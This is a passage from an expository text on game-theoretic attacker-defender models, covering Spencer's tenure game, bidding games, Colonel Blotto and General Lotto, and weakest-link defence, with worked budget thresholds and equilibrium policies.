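*Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (Raghu, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) describes a game in which a single sum replaces the backward calculation. Joel Spencer analysed the game in 1994, and Raghu, Irpan and colleagues used it to test learned policies because the right move is always known.

The attacker has pieces on a board with levels from 0 to K and wants to get at least one of them to level K. On each turn, the attacker divides the remaining pieces into two sets. The defender sees the division and destroys one set, and every piece in the other set moves up one level. The defender wins if no pieces are left.

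The formula gives each piece a weight of 2^−(K − level). A piece on level K − 1 weighs 1/2, a piece one level lower weighs 1/4, and so on. The potential of a position is the total weight:

potential = sum over all pieces of 2^−(K − level).

Spencer's theorem states that the defender can force a win exactly when the potential is below 1.

The weights come from imagining a defender who tosses a fair coin each turn to choose which set to destroy. A piece that needs three more moves then has a 1/8 chance of making all three, however the attacker divides the pieces. The potential is therefore the average number of pieces that would reach the top against this random defender. If this average is below 1, sometimes no piece arrives, so the attacker has no policy that always wins. Because the game is determined, the defender must have a policy that always wins, though this argument does not construct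 it.

The defender destroys the set with the higher potential. If the total potential is below 1, the surviving set has at most half of it, which is less than 1/2. Each survivor then moves up a level, which doubles its weight, so the new total is again below 1. A piece on level K would weigh 1 by itself, so no piece ever reaches that level. Every surviving piece rises on every turn, so the game ends within K turns.

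For the other direction, suppose that the potential is at least 1 and no piece has reached level K. The attacker needs to divide the pieces into two sets that each have a potential of at least 1/2. It can add pieces to the first set one at a time, from heaviest to lightest, until the set's potential reaches 1/2. Before the attacker adds a piece of weight w, the set's potential is a multiple of w, because all the earlier pieces are at least as heavy and every weight is a power of 1/2. One half is also a multiple of w, so a potential below 1/2 is at least w below it, and adding the piece cannot take it past 1/2. The first set therefore reaches exactly 1/2, and the remaining pieces have a total potential of at least 1/2.

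Whichever set the defender destroys, the potential of the other doubles to at least 1, so the attacker can repeat this every turn and never run out of pieces. Each survivor rises one level per turn, so one of them reaches level K.

With K = 3 and every piece on level 0, each piece weighs 1/8. Seven pieces have a potential of 7/8 and should lose, while eight have a potential of 1 and should win:

| Turn | Starting with 7 pieces | Potential | Starting with 8 pieces | Potential |
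|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 on level 0, divided 4 and 3 | 7/8 | 8 on level 0, divided 4 and 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 on level 1, divided 2 and 1 | 3/4 | 4 on level 1, divided 2 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 on level 2, divided 1 and 0 | 1/2 | 2 on level 2, divided 1 and 1 | 1 |
| End | None left | 0 | 1 on level 3 | 1 |

A defender facing seven pieces can lose through one wrong choice. If it destroys the set of three on the first turn, the other four pieces move to level 1, the potential is 1 and the attacker can force a win. When pieces stand on different levels, destroying the larger set can also be a mistake. Suppose K = 3 and the attacker puts a single piece on level 2 in one set and three pieces on level 0 in the other. The single piece weighs 1/2, while the other three together weigh only 3/8. A defender who destroys the set of three loses immediately.

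If the attacker's budget is the number of pieces it starts with on level 0, the threshold is 2^K. Each extra level doubles the number of pieces the attacker needs, so 20 levels can stop just over a million. Adding levels is unusually effective here because the defender may destroy half or more of the attacking force every turn without using any budget. If destroying each piece used one unit, a defender with a fixed budget could not stop an unlimited number of pieces, however many levels the board had.

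### Bidding for the right to move

In a bidding game, both sides pay for their moves. A token stands on one of several points joined by arrows, and the attacker wants to bring it to a target point. Each turn, both sides bid at the same time, up to the money they have left, and the higher bidder moves the token along an arrow. Both sides can see the token and the budgets but not each other's current bids, so the backward calculation argument doesn't apply directly, and researchers had to prove separately that thresholds exist.

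*Bidding Mechanisms in Graph Games* (Avni, Henzinger and Žikelić, 2019) compares several payment rules. Under Richman bidding, named after David Richman, the higher bidder pays the other player. Under poorman bidding, the higher bidder pays a bank, and the money leaves the game. The lower bidder pays nothing under either rule. Taxman bidding splits the payment between the bank and the other player.

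Start with Richman bidding, and let T(v) be the attacker's threshold when the token is at point v, as a share of all the money in the game. The attacker can force a win with more than this share, and the defender can with the attacker below it. The threshold is 0 at the target and 1 at any point from which the target is out of reach. At any other point, let v− and v+ be the next points with the lowest and the highest thresholds. The rule is a plain average:

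T(v) = ½ × [T(v−) + T(v+)].

Avni, Henzinger and Chonev (2017), in *Infinite-Duration Bidding Games*, give a proof that also reveals the right bid. Suppose the attacker has slightly more than T(v). It bids half the difference between T(v+) and T(v−):

- If it wins, it pays the bid and has slightly more than T(v−) left. It moves the token to v−.
- If it loses, the defender pays it at least as much as it had bid, so it now has more than T(v+). This is enough wherever the defender moves the token.

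The attacker's share therefore stays above the threshold at every point. If the arrows form no loops, the token must stop, and it can only stop at the target, because the threshold at a lost point is 1 and no share can exceed 1. For graphs with loops, the proof first finds the share needed to win within a fixed number of turns and then lets that number grow.

Now suppose the attacker must win k bids in a row, and a single win for the defender ends the attack. With no bids left to win, the threshold is 0. With one left, it is the average of 0 and 1, or 1/2. With two left, it is the average of 1/2 and 1, or 3/4. Each further bid halves the gap between the threshold and 1, so the attacker needs more than 1 − 2^−k of all the money, or more than 2^k − 1 times the defender's budget.

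For three bids the threshold is 7/8, or 700 units out of 800. If the attacker has 701 and the defender 99, the budgets develop as follows:

| Bid | Attacker has | Defender has | Attacker bids and pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 701 | 99 | 100 |
| Second | 601 | 199 | 200 |
| Third | 401 | 399 | 400 |

An attacker with 699 units fails against a defender with 101 if the defender bids everything it has each time. Each winning bid goes to the losing side, so even if the attacker wins ties, matching the first two bids leaves it with 396 units against the defender's 404, and the defender can win the third.

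The attacker needs so much because every successful move puts money in the defender's hands. Under poorman bidding it does not, and the defender's best plan is to bid its whole budget every time. The defender keeps the money whenever it loses, so the attacker must beat the same amount k times and needs more than k times the defender's budget. Avni, Henzinger and Ibsen-Jensen (2018), in *Infinite-Duration Poorman-Bidding Games*, prove the general rule:

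T(v) = T(v+) / [1 + T(v+) − T(v−)].

For k bids in a row, this gives thresholds of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to k/(k + 1), which is the same result expressed as a share. The two payment rules soon diverge:

| Bids the attacker must win in a row | Multiple of the defender's budget if the winner pays the loser | Multiple if the winner pays the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 |
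| 5 | 31 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10 |

Poorman bidding is usually the better model for security, because staff hours and computing time are used up and don't go to the opponent. Richman bidding suits closed systems with their own currency. Applying the exponential multiple from a Richman game to an ordinary contest would greatly overrate a defence with many layers. Under the poorman rule, the loser of each bid keeps the money, but in many real contests both sides lose what they commit. Avni, Meggendorfer and colleagues note that bidding games of that kind are much harder to solve, and that even very simple ones require complicated random policies.

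The attacker also needs a much smaller budget if it can recover from failure. Suppose it starts two steps from its target and a lost bid moves it back one step, so that the attack ends in failure only if it loses a bid on the outer step. Under Richman bidding, the threshold on the outer step is the average of 1 and the threshold on the inner step, and the threshold on the inner step is half the threshold on the outer step. The solution is 2/3 for the outer step and 1/3 for the inner step. The attacker therefore needs more than twice the defender's budget, compared with more than three times if it had to win two bids in a row. Under poorman bidding, the multiple falls from 2 to about 1.618, the golden ratio.

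Avni, Meggendorfer and colleagues have an exact formula for another form of recovery. In their race games, the attacker needs to win a bids before the defender wins b. Payments go to the bank, money comes in whole units and the attacker wins ties. Against a defender with X units, the attacker's threshold is

a × (X/b, rounded down).

If the defender has 10 units and the attacker must win three bids, the attacker needs 30 units when one defender win stops the attack, 15 when it takes two and 9 when it takes three. In the last case, the attacker can force a win with a smaller budget than the defender's because of rounding and the rule for ties.

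Rounding matters less as budgets grow. For poorman games without loops, the same paper proves that the threshold with whole units never exceeds the threshold with divisible money, and that the gap between them is at most a fixed amount, however large the budgets are.

If a fair coin decided who moves the token each turn, the attacker's chance of reaching the target under the best play would be 1 minus its Richman threshold. An attacker who must win k bids in a row would succeed with probability 2^−k, the same as the weight of a piece with k levels to climb in Spencer's game. No such link between thresholds and coin-flip probabilities is known for games in which the attacker tries to reach a target under poorman bidding, and some of their thresholds, like the one involving the golden ratio, are irrational.

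The threshold determines who wins when the attacker's share of the total budget is above or below it. When the share equals the threshold, the tie-breaking rule usually decides the winner, but *Robin Hood Reachability Bidding Games* (Almagor, Avni and Dafni, 2024) describes a variant in which neither side can then force a win. In this variant, the richer player gives the poorer one a fixed fraction of the difference between their budgets before every bid, and the winner of the bid then pays the loser.

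In the paper's example, the fraction is an eighth, and the attacker stands at a point with a threshold of 5/18. The player who wins the bid may leave the token there or move it to a second point, where the threshold is 7/18. An attacker with exactly 5/18 has 1/3 after the transfer. If its policy is to bid 1/18 or more, the defender bids nothing, and the attacker wins the bid but is back to 5/18 or less with no progress made. If its policy is to bid less than 1/18, the defender bids slightly more, still below 1/18, and moves the token to the second point, where the attacker has less than the 7/18 it needs. A similar argument defeats every fixed policy of the defender. The case matters little in practice, because a slight change in either budget removes it, but it shows that determinacy can fail when bids are simultaneous.

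### Defenders who have to travel

In the earlier allocation games, players placed units directly on their targets, but patrols, robots and repair crews have to travel. In *Dynamic Adversarial Resource Allocation*, Guan, Shishika and colleagues (2023) study a version of Colonel Blotto in which both sides move units around a graph, a set of locations (nodes) joined by links.

The attacker first places its Y units, and the defender sees them and places its own X units anywhere. They then take turns, starting with the attacker, and each sees the other's latest allocation before moving. On each turn, every unit may stay where it is or travel along one link. The attacker wins if, after one of its moves, it outnumbers the defender at any node that needs protection. The critical resource ratio, as Guan and colleagues call it, is the smallest ratio of X to Y that lets the defender prevent this.

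Their analysis uses the reachable set of an allocation, which contains every allocation that the same side can produce from it in one move. Because the attacker moves just before each check, the defender must already have enough units at every node to match whatever the attacker could bring there next. It must also be able to restore this condition after every possible attacker move. Guan and colleagues calculate the allocations from which the defender can hold out for one step, then for two, and so on. This is the same backward calculation as before, but with sets of allocations in place of single positions.

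The rules are simple enough that a ring of four nodes can be solved by hand. The nodes are numbered 1 to 4, with links 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1, and all four need protection. A single attacker at node 1 can be at node 4, 1 or 2 after its next move, so the defender needs a unit at each of those three. If the defender has only two units, one of the three is empty and the attacker takes it at once.

Three defending units are enough. Suppose they stand at nodes 4, 1 and 2 and the attacker moves from node 1 to node 2, where it threatens nodes 1, 2 and 3. The defender already has units at 1 and 2, and the unit at node 4 can reach node 3 in one move. If the attacker moves to node 4 instead, it threatens nodes 3, 4 and 1, and the unit at node 2 moves to node 3. If the attacker stays, so do the units. The ring looks the same from every node, so the defender can keep responding this way forever.

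With Y attackers, the defender can assign a separate team of three to each one, using 3Y defenders in total. Each attacker then always arrives at a node where a member of the team assigned to it is waiting, so attackers never outnumber defenders at any node. Fewer than 3Y defenders would fail, because the attacker can keep all Y units together at node 1 and threaten three nodes at full strength. The threshold for this ring is therefore exactly 3Y. The attacker gains nothing by splitting up here, and Guan and colleagues prove that this is true in general.

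The threshold depends more on how the nodes are linked than on how many there are. If all four nodes in the group are linked to each other, an attacker can strike any of them on its next move, so the defender needs 4Y units. In a ring of a hundred nodes, an attacker still threatens only three nodes at a time, and the defender can move its 3Y units to follow the attacker. The threshold therefore remains 3Y, whereas an attacker who could strike any node would raise it to 100Y.

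A defence may need more defenders than there are nodes within the attacker's reach, because the defenders must also get into position as the attacker moves. Suppose two hubs, A and B, are linked, and each is also linked to two outer nodes. An attacker at A threatens A, its two outer nodes and B, and four defenders can cover these with one at each. If the attacker then moves to B, it threatens B's two outer nodes, which only the defender at B can reach in time. That defender can cover only one of them, so the attacker can take the other on its next move.

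The defence works with a fifth defender waiting at B. When the attacker moves to B, the two defenders there go to B's outer nodes, the one at A moves to B, and the two at A's outer nodes move to A. The new formation mirrors the old one, so the defenders are ready if the attacker turns back. The threshold is 5Y. Four of the five defenders cover the attacker's immediate options, and the defence needs the fifth only because defenders travel no faster than attackers.

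A defender with a sufficient budget can still lose by following the wrong policy. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a defender with six units guards three nodes against two attackers. It starts with two units at each node and could hold forever by never moving. Instead it shifts to three, two and one. The attackers, who are at the adjacent second and third nodes, then gather at the third and outnumber the one defending unit there.

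## Calculating the guarantee when allocations are hidden

When both sides see every move, one more unit of budget can turn certain defeat into certain victory. When allocations are hidden, the defender can usually guarantee only that it will keep some share of what it protects on average, and that share depends on the ratio of the two budgets. The standard model for calculating the share is the Colonel Blotto game, which Borel described in 1921.

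Two sides secretly and simultaneously divide their budgets among n battlefields. Budgets are infinitely divisible. Each battlefield is worth the same to both sides. The side that allocates more to a battlefield wins its value, and a tie splits the value equally. A side's payoff is the total value it receives.

These rules are short, but solving the game took decades. Paarporn and Marden recount that Borel solved it for equal budgets and three equal battlefields. In 1950, Oliver Gross and Robert Wagner solved all games with two battlefields and gave Colonel Blotto his name. The economist Brian Roberson solved the case of unequal budgets and three or more equal battlefields in 2006.

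### What a fixed allocation can hold

Suppose a defender has 100 units and ten battlefields of equal value. As with two targets, the defender can be certain of holding every battlefield only by placing more than the attacker's whole budget on each, because ties are split. This is possible only if the attacker has fewer than 10 units. If the attacker has more than 10, some battlefield always has fewer units than the attacker could send there, even if the defender randomises. An attacker who sends everything to a battlefield chosen at random will therefore hit such a battlefield at least a tenth of the time.

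A defender who accepts some losses can manage with a much smaller budget, but only by randomising the allocation. An attacker who has 80 units and knows a fixed allocation can outbid the defender on the seven least defended battlefields, because those hold at most 70 units in total. Putting 10 units on every battlefield saves the other three, and no fixed allocation guarantees more. A random policy can guarantee saving six on average.

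### The General Lotto result

The easiest way to find that policy is to begin with average budgets. Colonel Blotto with average budgets is known as the General Lotto game. Scale the numbers so that the battlefield values v₁, ..., vₙ add up to 1, the stronger side has a budget of 1 and the weaker side has b, which is at most 1. Let the defender be the stronger side for now. In equilibrium, meaning that each side's policy is a best response to the other's, the bids on battlefield i are as follows:

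- The defender bids a random amount between 0 and 2vᵢ, with every amount equally likely.
- The attacker bids nothing with probability 1 − b, and otherwise a random amount between 0 and 2vᵢ, again with every amount equally likely.

The defender's average bid is vᵢ, so its average spending is 1. The attacker's average bid is b × vᵢ, so its average spending is b. Bichler and Ghosh give a short proof that neither side can do better.

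An attacker's bid of y on battlefield i beats the defender's random bid with probability y/(2vᵢ), or with certainty if y is above 2vᵢ. The bid therefore wins an average value of at most vᵢ × y/(2vᵢ) = y/2, which is half the bid on any battlefield. Across all battlefields, the attacker wins on average at most half of what it spends, or b/2.

Now take the defender. A bid of x on battlefield i wins whenever the attacker stays away, which has probability 1 − b, and otherwise with probability at most x/(2vᵢ). The average value won is at most

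(1 − b) × vᵢ + b × x/2.

Summed over all battlefields, this is at most (1 − b) + b/2 = 1 − b/2. The two sides' limits add up to 1, the whole value at stake, so each side gets exactly its limit.

The defender's policy works because uniform bids give the attacker the same value per unit of budget on every battlefield and at every bid size. If some battlefield or bid size gave more, the attacker would concentrate on it.

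For a defender with budget X and an attacker with budget Y, the guaranteed share of the total value is therefore

1 − Y/(2X) if X is at least Y, and X/(2Y) if X is smaller.

With equal budgets, each side gets half. A defender with twice the attacker's budget can guarantee three quarters, and one with half the attacker's budget can guarantee a quarter. Paarporn and Marden point out that the number of battlefields and their individual values don't affect the result.

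The defender's guarantee doesn't depend on what the attacker wants. It limits the defender's loss, measured by the defender's own valuation of the battlefields, so it holds even if the attacker values them differently. In that case, the attacker's behaviour is harder to predict. Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*, show that the game can then have several equilibria with different payoffs.

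### Fitting the bids into a hard budget

With 100 units and ten equal battlefields, the defender's bid on each battlefield should be uniform between 0 and 20. If the defender draws the ten bids independently, their total will exceed 100 about half the time, which an average budget allows but a hard budget does not.

The payoff is a sum over battlefields, so it depends only on how the bids on each battlefield are distributed. The defender can coordinate its bids as long as those distributions stay the same. For example, it can group the battlefields into five pairs, draw U uniformly between 0 and 20 for each pair, and put U units on one battlefield and 20 − U on the other. Each bid is still uniform between 0 and 20, and the total is always 100.

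An attacker with 80 units can similarly give up two battlefields chosen at random, arrange the other eight in four random pairs, and split 20 units within each pair. The attacker then abandons each battlefield with probability 0.2, as the General Lotto solution requires, and always uses exactly 80 units.

These two policies solve the game in which the defender has 100 units and the attacker has 80. On average, the defender holds six battlefields and the attacker takes four. Against the defender's policy, any attack that spends all 80 units and puts no more than 20 on any battlefield takes exactly four on average. For example, the attacker could put 20 on each of four battlefields and win all four for certain, or put 8 on each of the ten and win each with a probability of 0.4. If the defender needed to hold every battlefield, the coordination between bids would matter and a different formula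 would be required.

In the pairing trick, the attacker's distribution includes bids of up to 20 units, so an attacker with fewer than 20 can't follow it. In general, some bids are as high as 2vᵢ, and the weaker side must be able to make them, so no battlefield may be worth more than b/2. *An Algorithmic Solution to the Blotto Game using Multi-marginal Couplings* (Perchet, Rigollet and Le Gouic, 2022) proves that whenever this condition holds, each side can coordinate its General Lotto bids across battlefields so that every allocation fits a hard budget, and the payoffs remain b/2 and 1 − b/2. For n battlefields each worth 1/n, the condition is that b is at least 2/n.

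Simple pairs no longer work when battlefields have different values. Perchet and colleagues gave an algorithm that coordinates the bids approximately, and Bichler and Ghosh have since replaced it with an exact one whose running time is proportional to the number of battlefields. The exact algorithm first decides at random which battlefields to abandon, leaving at most one undecided. It then merges the rest into two or three groups whose bids rise and fall together. At most four quantities remain, and explicit formulas make them add up to the budget.

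Drawing the bids independently and then rescaling them to fit the budget is a cruder method, but it may be good enough when there are many battlefields. Vu, Loiseau and Silva (2019) prove in *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games* that the resulting error shrinks as the number of battlefields grows. With ten battlefields and a budget of 100 units, the total before rescaling is typically off by about 18 units, so rescaling distorts the bids considerably. With a thousand battlefields and 10,000 units, it is typically off by less than 2 percent.

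### When the attacker is much poorer

As the attacker's budget shrinks, it contests fewer battlefields but keeps bidding on the same scale. With 80 units it contests eight of the ten, with 50 units an average of five, and with 20 units two. Below 20 units this pattern ends, because the attacker doesn't have enough units to make the highest bids. Kovenock and Roberson write that the weaker side has then "exhausted his ability to shrink" the set of battlefields on which it concentrates.

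Roberson's 2006 solution covers this range, and Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, corrects its boundaries and restates the policies. If b is between 1/(n − 1) and 2/n, the weaker side's guaranteed share is

2/n − 2/(n² × b).

An attacker with 15 units against the defender's 100 has b = 0.15, and its share is 0.2 − 0.133, or one fifteenth. On average, the attacker takes two thirds of a battlefield and the defender holds 9.33. The General Lotto formula would give the attacker 0.75 of a battlefield, so the hard budget reduces its average winnings by about a ninth.

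The policies are still simple enough to check. The attacker picks two battlefields at random and splits its 15 units between them at a random point. A defender's bid of x, up to 15, wins with probability at most 0.8 + 0.2 × x/15. With 100 units spread over ten battlefields, the defender therefore wins at most 8 + 1.33 = 9.33 battlefields on average.

The defender never needs to bid above 15. On each battlefield it bids 15 with probability 1/3 and otherwise a uniformly random amount between 0 and 15, so its average bid is 10, as required. An attacking bid of y below 15 wins with probability y/22.5, so the attacker can win at most two thirds of a battlefield on average with 15 units.

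The tie rule matters in this calculation. If ties are split and the attacker puts all 15 units on one battlefield, it wins with probability 2/3 and ties with probability 1/3, which gives it 5/6 of a battlefield. The defender can prevent this by bidding very slightly more than 15 and trimming its other bids, which lets it get as close to 9.33 as it likes. Kovenock and Roberson note that the tie rule makes no difference in General Lotto, but that in this range of Colonel Blotto theorists must choose it carefully to avoid such approximations.

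As the attacker's budget rises from 10 to about 11.1 units, the payoff changes in infinitely many steps. On the lowest step, for example against 10.5 units, the defender can put slightly more than 10.5 on nine battlefields and leave nearly 5.5 on the tenth, chosen at random. The attacker doesn't have enough units for two bids above that amount, so it has one chance in ten of hitting the weak battlefield, and the defender holds 9.9 on average.

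If the attacker has at most 9 units, the defender can put 10 on every battlefield and win them all, whatever the attacker does. If 9 is only the attacker's average budget, the attacker can still win an expected 0.45 of a battlefield by staying away from each one 91 percent of the time and occasionally bidding up to 20 units. The defender can be certain of winning every battlefield only when the attacker faces a hard limit, so using the General Lotto formula in that case would underestimate the defender's position.

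### Whole units

Soldiers, patrol boats and analysts can only be assigned in whole units. Dziubiński worked out in 2025 how much this matters when the budgets are unequal. A defender with 100 units against an attacker's 80 on ten battlefields is still guaranteed six. Whole units also make no difference against any other attacker with between 20 and 100 units, because the defender's 100 units divide evenly among the battlefields and 100 and 10 are both even. An attacker with 18 or 19 units does very slightly better than in the divisible game. With 18, it takes 0.9 of a battlefield instead of 0.89.

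The attacker benefits when the defender's units don't divide evenly among the battlefields. Suppose the defender has 15 units for ten battlefields and the attacker has 8. If units were divisible, the defender would hold 7.33 battlefields on average. With whole units, the defender's best policy is to put two units on each of five randomly chosen battlefields and one on each of the other five. The attacker puts two units on each of four battlefields. Each pair beats a single unit and ties with another pair, so it wins 3/4 of a battlefield on average. The attacker therefore takes three battlefields on average, and the defender holds seven.

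Odd-numbered units add less to this attacker's total than even-numbered ones. With six units, the attacker can make three bids of two and take 2.25 battlefields. A seventh unit must be bid alone, so it can at best tie, and it adds only 0.25. An eighth unit completes another pair and adds 0.5. A defender who assumed that every attacking unit did equal damage would misjudge the effect of both the seventh and the eighth.

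Dziubiński's results do not cover some cases in which the attacker has far fewer units than the defender. With 100 defending units on ten battlefields, no formula for the guarantee is known when the attacker has 11 to 17 units, which includes the case of 15.

For an attacker with exactly 10 units, the paper gives a formula that guarantees the defender 9.5 battlefields. The defender achieves this by putting 10 units on every battlefield, since the attacker can then tie one. But the defender can do better by using that allocation only with probability 4/9 and otherwise putting 11 units on nine battlefields and one unit on the tenth, chosen at random. An attacker who sends all 10 units to one battlefield then takes 0.28 battlefields on average, and one who spreads them out to catch the weak battlefield takes no more. The true guarantee is therefore at least 9.72 battlefields. The proof of the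 formula overlooks allocations that leave a battlefield almost empty.

Where no formula exists, a computer can solve the whole-unit game directly. There are about 4.3 trillion ways to distribute 100 units over ten battlefields, far too many to assign a probability to each. Instead, the computer can go through the battlefields in order and track only how many units are left. A policy then becomes a flow through a network, with one number for each possible step from one count of remaining units to the next. About 41,000 numbers are enough, and finding the best flow is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

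*Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (Afiouni, Černý and colleagues, 2025) extends this method to conflicts in which the larger force doesn't automatically win. After allocating their units, the two sides play a further game on each battlefield, such as a choice of tactics, whose payoffs depend on the units present. If the overall payoff is the sum over battlefields, an equilibrium always exists and the linear program still finds it in reasonable time. If the payoff is the expected result on the worst battlefield, and both sides allocate units, there may be no equilibrium. The defender still has a max-min policy that guarantees it some payoff, but the minimax equation no longer ensures that the attacker can hold the defender to that payoff.

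### Bids between the grid points

Cutting divisible budgets into small units and solving the resulting whole-unit game may not solve the original game, as Bichler and Ghosh show with a two-battlefield example. In one version, the defender has 30 units, the attacker has 20, and each battlefield is worth half the total value.

On the grid of whole units, the following policies form an exact equilibrium. The attacker puts 0, 10 or 20 units on the first battlefield with equal probability and the rest on the second. The defender uses four allocations, listed below with the number of battlefields that three different attacks take from each:

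| Defender's allocation | Probability | Attack with 9 and 11 | Attack with 10 and 10 | Attack with 9.5 and 10.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 21 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 and 19 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 and 10 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 21 and 9 | 1/6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average taken | | 2/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |

An attacker restricted to whole units can beat the defender's 9 on the first battlefield or its 10 on the second, but can only tie on the other. It never averages more than 2/3 of a battlefield. An attacker that can use half units can beat both, which raises its average by a sixth of a battlefield, or a twelfth of the total value.

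Using smaller units doesn't help. With 300 smaller units against 200, the defender's policy uses 99, 101, 200 and 201 on the first battlefield, and an attacker who bids 99.5 gains just as much. The gain depends on how often the defender bids a particular amount, which a finer grid doesn't change. The attacker in the alert queue gained in a similar way by using chunks smaller than the defender had planned for.

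The grid contains a safe policy for this game. The defender can choose with equal probability between 8 and 22, 15 and 15, and 22 and 8. No attack with 20 units ever takes both battlefields, and every such attack, on the grid or off it, takes neither against at least one of the three allocations. The attacker therefore wins at most 2/3 of a battlefield on average. This policy has no exploitability in the divisible game, while the equilibrium in the table has an exploitability of 1/12 of the total value. Checking only whole-unit attacks doesn't reveal this difference.

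Bichler and Ghosh's remedy is to choose which attacks to test a policy against. If a defender uses only finitely many bid sizes on a battlefield, the attacker gains nothing from most of the amounts in between. Each of its bids might as well be zero, equal to one of the defender's bids, or slightly more than one of these amounts. A combination of such bids fits within the attacker's budget if the matched amounts add up to less than the budget, or to exactly the budget if none of them has to be exceeded. This reduces infinitely many attacks to a finite list that still contains a best response.

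Their algorithm, published in November 2026, builds on this idea and is the first efficient approximation for arbitrary budgets and battlefield values. Given a tolerance ε, it finds a pair of policies from which neither side can gain more than ε of the total value by switching. The algorithm simulates repeated play. In each round, both sides shift towards bids that have done well and select an allocation within the hard budget that keeps their overall bidding close to those choices. Each side's final policy picks at random from the allocations it selected during the simulation.

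"Efficient" here means that the running time grows as a fixed, high power of 1/ε and nearly in proportion to the size of the input. The main term in the bound for ten battlefields is about 300 million arithmetic operations at a tolerance of 5 percent and a trillion at 1 percent, before constant and logarithmic factors. When no battlefield is worth more than b/2, the exact method based on General Lotto is much faster, so the general algorithm is mainly useful for very unequal budgets or for games dominated by one valuable battlefield.

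### From an even contest to certainty

For a defender with 100 divisible units on ten equal battlefields, the guarantees are:

| Attacker's units | Defender's budget as a multiple | Battlefields held with the best fixed allocation | Average held with the best random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 80 | 1.25 | 3 | 6 |
| 50 | 2 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 15 | 6.7 | 9 | 9.33 |
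| 10.5 | 9.5 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 9 | 11.1 | 10 | 10 |

Secrecy helps the defender most when the budgets are close. Against an attacker with an equal budget, randomising raises the guarantee from one battlefield to five. When the defender has exactly five times the attacker's budget, randomising adds nothing, because an attacker with 20 units facing 10 on every battlefield can win one or tie two, and either result counts as taking one battlefield.

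A defender who wants to guarantee an average share s of the value, where s is at least one half, needs a budget of

X = Y / (2 × (1 − s)),

provided that the General Lotto condition holds. This is the threshold budget for that standard. Moving from half the value to three quarters takes twice the attacker's budget, and 90 percent takes five times. Over this whole range, a slightly smaller budget means a slightly smaller guarantee, with no point at which the defence suddenly collapses. Certainty of holding everything requires more than ten times the attacker's budget on ten battlefields and more than a hundred times on a hundred, although five times is still enough to guarantee 90 percent on average in both cases.

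## Adjusting for the number and value of the targets

A defender with five times the attacker's budget can hold nine targets out of ten on average, but some defenders must hold every target. In a network, for example, an intruder who exploits a single flaw may gain control of the whole system. Arce, Kovenock and Roberson (2012), in *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies*, describe the same problem in counterterrorism. They quote the IRA's statement, "We only have to be lucky once," issued after its bomb at a Brighton hotel failed to kill Margaret Thatcher.

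Under a weakest-link objective, the defender succeeds only if every target holds. Arce and colleagues trace the name to the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who imagined a circular island whose inhabitants each build a stretch of dike. The lowest stretch determines how safe the whole island is from a flood.

### When every target must hold

With average budgets and n targets, the comparison that matters is

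a = nY/X.

The defender's guaranteed chance of keeping every target is

1 − a/2 if a is at most 1, and 1/(2a) if a is larger.

This is the General Lotto formula with the attacker's budget multiplied by n. For ten targets, the two objectives compare as follows:

| Defender's budget as a multiple of the attacker's | a | Guaranteed chance that all ten hold | Guaranteed average share, if the defender aims for that instead |
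|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5% | 50% |
| 2 | 5 | 10% | 75% |
| 5 | 2 | 25% | 90% |
| 10 | 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 75% | 97.5% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 95% | 99.5% |

To reach 95 percent, the defender needs ten times the attacker's budget if the average counts, but a hundred times if everything must hold.

When a is at most 1, the defender draws one amount uniformly at random between 0 and 2X/n and puts that amount on every target. With probability a, the attacker picks one target at random and sends it an amount drawn uniformly from the same range. Otherwise it does not attack. On average, the defender spends X and the attacker spends a × X/n = Y.

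To check the defender's guarantee, suppose the attacker sends yᵢ units to target i. The attacker then takes that target with probability at most n × yᵢ/(2X). The probability of losing at least one target is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is at most n/(2X) times the total number of units sent. The attacker sends Y units on average, so it succeeds with probability at most nY/(2X), or a/2.

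The attacker's policy stops the defender from doing any better. The defender wins whenever the attacker stays away. When the attacker does attack, each defending unit has only a 1 in n chance of being at the right target, and a defender who spends X on average wins at most half the time. The defender's overall chance of winning is therefore at most (1 − a) + a/2 = 1 − a/2.

When a is above 1, the defender's best strategy is to do nothing with probability 1 − 1/a and otherwise put the same random amount between 0 and 2Y on every target. The attacker now attacks in every play, sending between 0 and 2Y to one random target. With ten targets and equal budgets, the defender defends in one play out of ten, spends ten times its budget on average when it does, and wins half of those plays, which gives the 5 percent. The defender must abandon all the targets together, because if it decided separately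 for each one, it would defend all ten only once in ten billion plays.

In a related model in *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007), the defender also sometimes surrenders without any effort. Its payoff is zero when there are many fronts, even if it has an advantage on each.

Human attackers seem to concentrate their forces in much the same way. In the experiments in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018), attackers typically hit at most one target, with a random level of force. The theory predicts this when the larger force always wins. But participants did the same when a larger force only improved the odds, a case where the theory predicts attacks on every target. The defender's guarantee covers every kind of attack, so it doesn't depend on this behaviour.

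### Can the attacker save up?

Suppose the defender of ten targets has exactly ten times the attacker's budget. If both budgets are hard and the defender wins ties, this is just enough to guarantee keeping all ten. Under the formula for average budgets, the defender has only a 50 percent chance of doing so.

If the defender always put Y units on each target, an attacker whose budget limits only the average number of units it sends per play could send slightly more than Y in nearly every play and nothing in the rest, and it would almost always win. The defender therefore has to randomise, and the best it can guarantee is an even chance of winning.

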